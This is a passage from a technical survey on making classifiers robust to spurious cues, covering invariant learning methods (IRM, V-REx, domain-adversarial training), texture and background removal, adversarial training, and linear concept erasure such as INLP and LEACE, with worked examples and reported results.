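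Any set of variables with a stable relation to the label gives a worst-case guarantee, even if the variables are not causes. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites a proof by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues that the best predictor based on such a set has the lowest worst-case squared error over all distributions that share the relation. Everything else can again vary freely across these distributions. The 2026 paper instead considers only the environments that the possible interventions would produce, and it gives conditions under which one particular stable set is still optimal.

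### Counterfactual invariance

For photographs and text, naming a factor that should not matter is often easier than listing the causes of the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this factor Z and write X(z) for the input that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if changing only Z never changes its prediction, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

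Nobody can photograph the same gull over the sea and in a forest at the same moment, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that engineers can check on ordinary data where Z is recorded. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the other way around.

- **The label causes the input.** A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, and the task is to predict the star rating from the text. The film's genre is Z. Predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating, or f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
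- **The input causes the label.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, and the task is to predict the votes. The review's sentiment is Z. If a hidden common cause links sentiment to votes, predictions must be independent of sentiment overall, or f(X) ⊥ Z.

If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to every film, even a perfect predictor will predict higher ratings for romantic comedies on average, so requiring predictions to be independent of genre overall would penalise correct ones. Predictions should instead be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. For helpfulness, Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text that sentiment does not influence is also statistically independent of sentiment. A predictor that uses only this part will therefore have the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews. If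 the link between sentiment and helpfulness comes instead from how the data were selected, the condition of independence within each label can apply here too.

Makar and colleagues avoid the conflict in another way when the label causes the input. They first weight the training examples so that the label and the cue are no longer correlated, then require overall independence. They show that requiring it without the weights produces a less accurate model.

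To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, with a penalty on the difference between its predictions for the two values of Z. In one experiment they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, for example by changing "the" to "thexxxxx", so that the marking predicted the score. The label causes the input here, so the correct penalty under the theory is the one applied within each label. That penalty had little effect on accuracy, and swapping the marks changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the penalty for overall independence, swapping the marks changed at least 2.8% of them, and strong versions of the penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, on recognising product categories, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

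The right penalty also helped with the negation words in MultiNLI, considerably raising accuracy on the worst group while lowering overall accuracy only slightly. The penalty for overall independence brought no improvement. These results support the claim about causal direction, but the conditions are necessary, not sufficient, so a model can satisfy them across a dataset and still change its answer on individual examples.

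Veitch and colleagues prove that counterfactual invariance is also not always optimal in the worst case. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which makes the review more helpful. Detail then depends on sentiment (Z), so an invariant predictor of helpfulness must ignore detail, even though it is useful in every environment. The invariant predictor is optimal if the link between Z and the label is purely spurious, meaning that everything useful in the input lies in the part that Z does not affect. The proof also requires that every value of Z occurs with more than one label.

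### Three ways to train for invariance

Labels for the unwanted cue are often missing. Three well-known training methods instead use data from several environments. Each tries to make a different quantity the same across environments. In the table, Φ is the part of the network that turns an input into a representation.

| Method | Quantity that should not vary | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | The distribution of the representation | P_e(Φ(X)) |
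| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | The best classifier on top of the representation | argmin_w R^e(w∘Φ) |
| Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) | The average loss | R^e(f) |

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset, Colored MNIST, on which these differences are easy to see. They assigned handwritten digits 0–4 to one class and 5–9 to the other. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so shape agrees with the label in about 75% of images. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

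A small network trained by ERM classified 87.4% of the training images correctly, but only 17.1% of the test images. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. Training for the worse of the two known environments does not solve the problem, because colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in both, and shape only 75%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports that a network trained this way scored 88.9% in training and 22.3% on the test. To reject colour, a method has to treat the change in its accuracy from 80% to 90% between environments as a sign that it may change much more in new ones.

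#### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training addresses a slightly different problem, in which engineers have labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from the target. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, base it on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, the bound for a classifier h is

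R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d(S, T) + β.

R_S and R_T are the error rates in the source and target environments. The divergence d measures how well a classifier of the same kind could tell the two environments apart. Engineers train such a classifier and estimate d as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate, so the estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. The last term, β, is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier of this kind can reach on both environments.

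Ganin and colleagues try to make the first two terms small at once. Their network has a feature extractor, a label predictor, and a domain classifier that predicts the environment from the features. The domain classifier minimises its loss, L_domain. The extractor in effect minimises L_label − λL_domain, where L_label is the label predictor's loss.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier lets ordinary software train all three parts together. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes this layer, which passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The gradient that improves the domain classifier therefore pushes the extractor towards features that reveal less about the environment. Ganin and colleagues improved on earlier results in classifying product reviews and images from new sources.

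But a cue's distribution can stay the same while its relationship to the label changes. In Colored MNIST, about half the digits are red and half green in every environment. A representation that contains only colour therefore has nearly the same distribution everywhere, so domain-adversarial training barely penalises it. In the bound, β is large for this representation, because no classifier that uses only colour does well in both the training and test environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that engineers often treat β as a constant, although it depends on the representation. Matching distributions can even raise the error when class proportions differ between environments.

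A variant of the method matches the distribution of the representation separately within each class. This variant would discard colour, and Arjovsky and colleagues expect it could perform as well as IRM on Colored MNIST. They also expect it to fail if some digits become more common in one environment, even though the relationship between digits and labels stays the same.

#### Invariant risk minimization

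IRM compares what the representation implies about the label in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues state it as a problem with two levels:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ R^e(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The outer level looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w with low total loss. The inner level is their condition for an invariant representation, that the same classifier is the best in every environment. Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier in every environment again after each change to Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

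minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1 ] over Φ.

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a number that multiplies it. The gradient is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

For a network that uses only colour, the best level of confidence depends on how often colour is right. Classifiers usually express confidence as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The best value is 1.39 in an environment where colour is right 80% of the time and 2.20 where it is right 90% of the time. No single value is best in both environments, so the penalty cannot be zero in both. For a network that uses only shape, the best value is 1.10 in both environments, so the penalty can be zero.

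On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, even though colour was not specified as the cue to ignore. Its test score was far above ERM's 17.1% and not far below the 73.0% of a network given the images without colour.

The theory behind this success is limited. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, if the environments include every intervention that doesn't change how the label depends on its direct causes, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only those causes. Real training sets contain only a few environments, but for linear models they prove that invariance in training carries over to all environments if the training environments are varied enough and number more than d − r + d/r, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation. With 100 dimensions and a rank of 1, that is about 200 environments. They could not prove a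 similar theorem for nonlinear networks, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version of the method can fail to find the invariant predictor.

#### Equal risk across environments

V-REx has a simpler objective, which penalises differences in the loss itself:

minimise β·Var(R₁, …, R_m) + Σ_e R_e.

R₁ to R_m are the average losses in the m training environments. The weight β is unrelated to the term of the same name in the adaptation bound. With the error rate as the loss, a rule that follows colour has losses of 0.20 and 0.10 in Colored MNIST, which sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. A rule that follows shape has losses of 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 0.50 and have no variance. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the shape rule once β exceeds 80. Choosing that rule raises the loss in both training environments but protects against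 a larger shift.

A related method in the same paper, minimax risk extrapolation, makes the assumed range of shifts explicit. It minimises the largest weighted sum of the training losses, where the weights add up to one but some can be negative. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the colour rule has a loss of 1.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25, the same as the shape rule. These weights describe an imagined environment where colour is right 75% of the time. Describing the test environment, where colour is right 10% of the time, would require weights of 8 and −7. The engineer's limit on the negative weights determines how far the method extrapolates from the difference between the two training environments.

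V-REx scored 68.7% on the Colored MNIST test and the minimax version 66.1%, both close to IRM. But equal loss is the wrong goal when some environments are harder than others. Wong and colleagues give the example of hospitals with different shares of smokers. Smoking can have the same relation to lung cancer in all of them, but if the diagnosis is harder for smokers, even the right predictor will make more errors at hospitals with more smokers. V-REx may then select the wrong features even with unlimited data. In their analysis, IRM does not have this flaw, but it can need much more data when the stable features are distributed differently across environments.

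Success on Colored MNIST also depended on how the researchers chose the settings. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that some of its scores came from tuning on the test set, which is not possible when the future environment is unknown. The paper also compares ERM, IRM and V-REx on four datasets from DomainBed, a suite of tests for new environments, with settings chosen on data from the training environments. All three methods averaged between 70% and 71% across the four datasets, and scored about 52% each on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST. This may be partly because a network that follows colour does better on the training environments, so choosing settings on data from those environments favours a weak penalty.

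## Removing cues from inputs and training data

IRM and V-REx rely on the training algorithm to find the unstable cue by comparing environments. The methods in this section need only one environment, but the engineer must either name the cue or simulate a change in it.

### Low-pass filters and noise

The simplest method puts a low-pass filter L in front of the network, both in training and in use, so that the network computes h(L(x)). Two images that differ only in the frequencies L deletes are identical after filtering, so the network produces the same output for both. None of the other methods below offers a guarantee of this kind.

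In Jo and Bengio's experiment on CIFAR-10, removing high frequencies with a low-pass filter lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. But the low-pass network's error rate more than doubled when they deleted random frequencies instead, so the filtering did not protect it against a different alteration.

Gaussian noise has a similar but softer effect. Each time the network trains on an image, the engineer adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ², to each pixel value. This noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but natural images are weak at high frequencies, so the noise obscures fine patterns first.

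In a linear model, the effect of adding noise to the training inputs can be calculated exactly. Suppose the model predicts the label from uncorrelated frequency components, where component k has variance S_k and covariance c_k with the label. Least squares gives the component a weight of c_k/S_k without noise and c_k/(S_k + σ²) with noise of variance σ² in each component. A component keeps about 99% of its weight if its variance is 100σ², but only about 1% if its variance is σ²/100. For deep networks, *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* infers that a model robust to noise has probably learned to rely little on high frequencies, though noise training can lower accuracy under other corruptions, such as fog.

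### Replacing textures

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, removed texture from the training images with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture but gives it the colours and surface patterns of another. Their version passes a photograph and a painting through a trained network, rescales the photograph's activations to match the mean and standard deviation of the painting's, and turns the result back into an image. They did this once for each ImageNet photograph, using a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. A cat in the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps its outline but has brushwork in place of fur.

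To check that the texture cue was gone, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks that classify images using only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without using the patches' arrangement. Such a network had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% on the stylized version. A normal ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylized images, so they still contained enough information for the task.

The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images also relied much more on shape. When shown images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, it chose the shape's class in 81% of the decisions that matched either class, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues take as a sign that shape-based features transfer well. However, they started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet,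 so this result doesn't show what a network learns from stylized images alone.

Training on stylized images alone lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on stylized and ordinary images together raised it to 74.6%, and also reduced the error score on a benchmark of 15 image corruptions from 76.7 to 69.3, although none of the corruptions was in the training data. The evidence for robustness to these corruptions therefore comes from a network whose training favored relying less on texture but not ignoring it, since texture still predicted the label in half of the training images.

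Texture is also only one kind of fine detail. The network trained on stylized images alone handled almost every distortion better than an ordinary network did, but it was worse at recognising blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because the paintings contain many high frequencies and the network relied on sharp edges.

*What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* reports that training on photographs restyled with other photographs, rather than with paintings, also improved robustness. On a large dataset of materials, photographic styles worked about as well as paintings or better. For most style-transfer methods, the benefit shrank when the style had to come from a photograph of the same class, which the paper attributes to less diverse styles. Another possible reason is that a cat restyled with another cat still has fur, so texture continues to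 predict the label.

### Penalising texture and small patches

Two methods from 2019 change the training rather than the images. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) starts from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, an old measure of texture that counts how often a pixel of one shade lies next to a pixel of another. With 16 shades of grey, this gives a 16 × 16 table that describes the texture of an image but not the position of anything in it.

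They built a trainable version of this table and tested it on a mixture of four sets of digit images. A simple classifier could use its output to identify which set an image came from about 70% of the time (chance is 25%), but could identify the digit only about 15% of the time (chance is 10%).

Their method, HEX, adds this texture branch to an ordinary network and works as follows.

1. For a batch of images, the network computes class scores F_A from its ordinary representation and the texture branch together. F_A has one row per image and one column per class.
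2. It computes a second set of scores, F_G, from the texture branch alone, with zeros in place of the ordinary representation.
3. Training uses F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)F_A. This is what remains of F_A after a linear regression on F_G.
4. In use, the network has zeros in place of the texture branch.

If four images have texture scores of (1, −1, 1, −1) and full scores of (3, −1, 1, −3) for a single class, the regression coefficient is 8/4 = 2. Subtracting twice the texture scores from the full scores leaves (1, 1, −1, −1), which is uncorrelated with texture. The network can lower its loss only by improving this remainder.

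Wang, He and colleagues tested HEX on PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy over the four tests rose from 67.0% to 70.2% with AlexNet, an early image network, although HEX used no style labels. On a dataset of office objects, HEX helped only when the test images had unfamiliar backgrounds. When the test backgrounds resembled some of those in training, it lowered accuracy, in one case from 40.5% to 34.3%. The texture branch also picks up some information about the object, which the projection then removes.

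Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, do not define texture at all. They treat any cue that a small patch reveals by itself as superficial. Their method, patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR), attaches a small side classifier h to an early layer g. At each of the N positions in that layer, h tries to predict the label from the activations there, which depend on only a few neighbouring pixels. The classifier h minimises its own loss, while the main network minimises

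ℓ(f(g(x)), y) − (λ/N) Σᵢ ℓ(h(g(x)ᵢ), y),

where f is the rest of the network and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the gradient reversal of domain-adversarial training, except that the side classifier predicts the label and not the environment. The early layer learns to hide whatever single patches reveal about the class, so the later layers have to combine information from several patches.

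PAR raised average accuracy on PACS from 67.0% to 71.3%. The largest gain was on sketches, from 54.0% to 62.6%, perhaps because a network trained on the other styles can rely on colour, which sketches lack. Wang, Ge and colleagues also collected ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, on which PAR raised accuracy only from 12.0% to 13.1%. PAR corrected 1,617 of AlexNet's errors there, including a stethoscope that AlexNet had called a hook, but introduced 1,098 new ones. It mistook keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles, which have a similar overall layout. Wang, Ge and colleagues accept that PAR can reduce accuracy on familiar data when local patterns indicate the class, as the streaks on a song sparrow's breast would.

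### Adversarial training as removal

In adversarial training, the engineer specifies a set Δ of changes that should not affect the answer, such as all changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, and does not need to name a cue. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes training as an outer minimisation of E[max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(h(x + δ), y)] over the network's weights, with an inner maximisation over the changes δ. For each batch, the training algorithm alters the images in several small steps that raise the loss, bringing any pixel change that exceeds the limit back within it. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

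The invisible checkerboard shows why non-robust features stop helping a classifier under attack. The checkerboard equals the label, but an attacker can shift it by 4. Under ordinary training, a weight w on it adds w to the classifier's score for the correct class. Under attack, it adds w − 4|w|, which is −3w for a positive weight and −5|w| for a negative one. The best weight is therefore zero, even though the cue remains in the data. More generally, a feature of usefulness ρ that an attacker can shift by s is worth using only if ρ is greater than s.

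On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training, compared with ordinary training, raised accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1% to 87.8%. Under attacks of up to 16/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 14.2%.

### The robustified dataset

If adversarial training works by discouraging the use of certain features, then ordinary training on images without those features should also produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the "robustified" version of CIFAR-10, the counterpart to their relabelled datasets.

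1. They adversarially trained a network and took its last internal representation, g, as a list of the features that a robust model uses.
2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, regardless of its class, as a starting point.
3. They changed the starting image step by step to minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, the distance between its representation and that of x.
4. They gave the resulting image x_r the label of x, and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

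The features in g now have nearly the same values as in x, so they predict the label about as well as before. Everything else should be left over from the starting image, which has nothing to do with the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with the representation of an ordinarily trained network. They tested every network on the original test images, with attacks limited by the Euclidean length of the change:

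| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that removing features from a dataset can produce robustness. The control supports this conclusion, because it used the same procedure and produced almost no robustness. But training on the robustified images gave much less protection than adversarial training. Part of the gap arose because the new network was trained on unusual images and tested on normal ones. Under the weaker attack, its accuracy was about 62% on robustified test images, 14 points higher than on the originals.

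Later tests with stronger attacks were less favourable. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) trained several models on a robustified dataset, and all of them failed against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Li and colleagues also found limited robustness and concluded that robust features are not enough without a change to the training itself, since some of the vulnerability may not come from the data.

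#### Features or bugs

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026. With changes of up to 3/255 per pixel value, the network trained on robustified images scored 42.2% and the adversarially trained one 83.2%. At 8/255, they scored 2.0% and 61.6%. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, seven times the smaller limit in the table, so the 2.0% does not contradict the earlier 48.2%. Comparing the two networks under the same attack is more informative than comparing those two scores.

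The gap has two possible explanations. The robustified images might contain only robust features, and the remaining failures might come from flaws specific to one network, which Nakkiran had described and which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. In that case the removal worked, but removal is not enough. Alternatively, the new network might have learned non-robust features from the images, which would mean the removal failed.

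To separate the two, Crawford and colleagues used their test for bugs, which compares the attacked network with four others trained from different starting points. They calculated

JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x_src), f̃(x_adv)) / ρ.

Here f̃ is the average output of the four other networks, x_src is the original image and x_adv is the attacked one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between unaltered images of the two classes. If an attack turns "dog" into "frog", a score near 1 means the other networks' outputs changed about as much as they would between a real dog and a real frog, so the attack must have altered a feature they share. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly changed, which indicates a bug.

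For the network trained on robustified images, only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10. Most of the successful attacks therefore exploited shared features, so bugs cannot explain the gap. Crawford and colleagues then used this network's representation to build a second robustified dataset. Like the control images, the new images mostly looked like the random images they started from, which suggests that the network had learned features similar to an ordinary network's.

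Their explanation is that robust features are built partly out of useful non-robust ones. The features a network uses depend on both the dataset and how the network processes its input. For example, an image that preserves a robust model's response to a bird's bill may also preserve faint pixel patterns that occur with the bill, and a new network can learn to use those patterns instead.

The measure assumes that networks trained from different starting points learn the same features, so a real feature that only one network had learned would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum. But another of their experiments supports the distinction. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, reduced the share of attacks at 3/255 that scored below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2%. However, the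 average change needed to manipulate the network's features stayed at a Euclidean length of 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. So adversarial training seems to make a network's features harder to manipulate, even though a new network trained on robustified images does not gain this property.

### Swapping and regenerating backgrounds

A background is easier to isolate than a non-robust feature because it occupies its own part of the image. Roder and Schweighofer used this separation in their method, AutoBackSwap.

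1. A person marks which squares of a 16 × 16 grid contain the bird. For Waterbirds, one annotator marked 287 images in a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these to separate bird from background in the remaining training images.
3. A generative model fills the hole that the bird leaves in each background.
4. During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts the birds and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the label.

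Roder and Schweighofer compared this with other methods on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. These are the worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Full training set | Without the two small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group | 82.2% | 27.6% |
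| Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier method that uses exact outlines of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

On the full training set, AutoBackSwap was only about two points ahead of retraining the last layer. It helps most when no training image breaks the link between bird and background, because it creates such images itself. The quality of the filled-in background mattered little, and filling the hole with scrambled pixels lowered the score by only a few points. Cutting off parts of the birds was much more harmful.

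The benefit was less consistent on Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of four dog breeds in different surroundings. AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3% in one of the hardest settings, but made no difference in the easiest. CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, scored 79.9% in the same hard setting without any training on the task, but only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the Spawrious score to the many dog pictures in such models' training data.

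In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) generate new backgrounds instead of reusing old ones. Existing segmentation models outline the object, and an image generator repaints everything around it from prompts such as "lake" or "mountain", producing four versions of each training image. The network first learns similar representations for versions of the same object and distinct representations for different objects. It then learns the labels through ordinary training followed by Group DRO.

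Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. Much of this gain may not come from the new backgrounds, since Yadav and colleagues report 91.6% for Group DRO alone and 92.3% for retraining the last layer, both within the margin of error. Accuracy was 89.6% when they trained directly on the generated images, without the step that matches representations. The evidence for their method is stronger on MetaShift, another dataset with misleading surroundings, where it scored 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for Group DRO and 78.3% for the best earlier method.

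Both background methods work because their designers knew that the background was the problem. Roder and Schweighofer also tried heavy augmentation aimed at no particular cue, which blended images together, pasted patches from one into another and changed their colours at random. With the full Waterbirds training set, this barely changed worst-group accuracy. When the two small groups were left out of training, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%, possibly because it strengthened the network's reliance on the background. Roder and Schweighofer warn that AutoBackSwap, which targets only the background, does nothing about a spurious cue on the object itself, because the program would cut out and paste that cue along with the bird.

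## Removing concepts from inside a trained network

Many cues have no clear boundary in the input, so a program can't cut them out as it can the background of a photograph. A biography can reveal someone's gender through pronouns, a first name, the name of a college or the choice of adjectives, and cutting all of these would damage the rest of the text. A trained network represents each biography as a vector of activations, and engineers can try to remove gender from that vector instead.

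### Repeated null-space projection

A linear classifier outputs the sign of w·x + b, so it uses only the component of the representation x along w. Subtracting that component leaves x − (w·x)w/‖w‖², for which the classifier gives the same answer whatever the input. This edit is a projection onto the null space of w, the set of vectors for which w·x is zero.

One such projection is rarely enough, because a new classifier can often find the concept along another direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the edit, in a method called iterative null-space projection (INLP).

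1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project all the representations onto its null space.
3. Train another classifier on the result, and continue until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

They first tried INLP on GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words, using words that lean towards one gender. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions to remove from data, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, from pairs such as "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

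Ravfogel and colleagues' larger test used Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 393,000 short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier can use gender as a cue to profession because, for example, most nurses in the data are women. They measured this by the gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions. With representations from BERT, INLP reduced the typical gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

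That result took 300 classifiers, and the direction removed for each one might also have carried other information. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two classes' average vectors, blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining structure less.

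### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. No linear predictor can recover a concept Z from a representation X exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept:

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every z.

Linear predictors cannot recover the concept Z from the representation X exactly when Z has zero covariance with every coordinate of X. "Cannot recover" means that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant one, for any convex loss, such as the log loss used to train most classifiers.

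One direction of the proof relies on convexity. A linear predictor's average loss on each class is at least its loss on that class's average vector. If all the classes have the same average vector, the predictor gives the same output there for every class, so it can do no better than a constant. In the other direction, if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the log loss.

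A threshold can still predict the concept when the condition holds. Suppose a representation is a single number that is always 0 for land backgrounds, while for water it is −1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a cut-off at −0.5 correctly classifies all the land backgrounds and 75% of the water ones. Training with log loss would not find that cut-off, because the loss is lowest when the weight on the number is zero.

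Many edits make the averages equal, including replacing every vector with zeros. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the representations. For a concept with two values, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where μ is the average of all the representations and d is the difference between the two class averages. The fraction is, up to scale and a constant, the best linear estimate of the concept from x. LEACE subtracts d in proportion to that estimate.

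#### An example in two dimensions

An example from Belrose and colleagues, adapted here to birds, shows how deleting a coordinate differs from making the least change. The first coordinate is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second is the sum of the first coordinate and the background, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. All four combinations of bird and background are equally common.

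| Image | Original | Second coordinate deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The average is (0, 1) for water and (0, −1) for land, so d is (0, 2). Deleting the second coordinate and applying LEACE both make the two averages equal. Deletion changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2, while LEACE changes them by only 1 because LEACE keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first one predicts.

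If 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background, as in the Waterbirds training set, and the two kinds are equally common, the same formula sets both coordinates to the bird's value minus 0.9 times the background's value. A waterbird scores 0.1 on water and 1.9 on land, while a landbird scores −0.1 on land and −1.9 on water. The average is zero for both backgrounds, which meets the erasure's criterion for success. But the two most common kinds of image, which were 2 apart on the first coordinate, are now only 0.2 apart, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. Among waterbirds alone, the score also still clearly reveals the background.

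#### Concepts correlated with the label

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. If a two-valued concept is correlated with a two-valued label, a representation can hide the concept from linear predictors both in the whole dataset and within each label only if it also loses all linear information about the label. As in the film-genre example from Veitch and colleagues, even a perfect score would differ on average between backgrounds. The averages can be equal only if the same bird scores lower on a water background than on land.

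They propose removing only the differences in averages within each label. In the correlated example, this would leave the first coordinate unchanged and make the second a multiple of it, so the representation would reveal the background only through the kind of bird. Ravfogel and colleagues had made a similar adjustment to INLP, training each classifier on biographies from a single profession.

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score on collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731,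 and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Erasure within each diagnosis lowered that score only to 0.865. An attacker who knew the diagnosis detected the tube about equally well after either method, scoring 0.771 and 0.767, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

The advantage depends on a strong correlation. It was small on CelebA, a dataset of faces, where most of the attribute pairs tested were only weakly correlated.

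The conflict may also explain a result from Belrose and colleagues on the Bias in Bios dataset. LEACE reduced the gender gap in recognising professions from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. If the edited representations still encoded gender within professions, the new classifier could have used it.

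### Readers that are not linear

A nonlinear classifier can still detect some concepts that satisfy the linear condition. Suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. Both class averages are (0, 0), so linear erasure removes nothing, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for every point in the first class and −1 for every point in the second.

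In real representations too, nonlinear networks can recover concepts that linear classifiers mostly cannot. After INLP, linear classifiers could only guess gender from the word vectors, but a small nonlinear network still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the CelebA representations of four image networks. On new images, linear classifiers reached average AUROC scores of only 0.538 to 0.554, while small nonlinear networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

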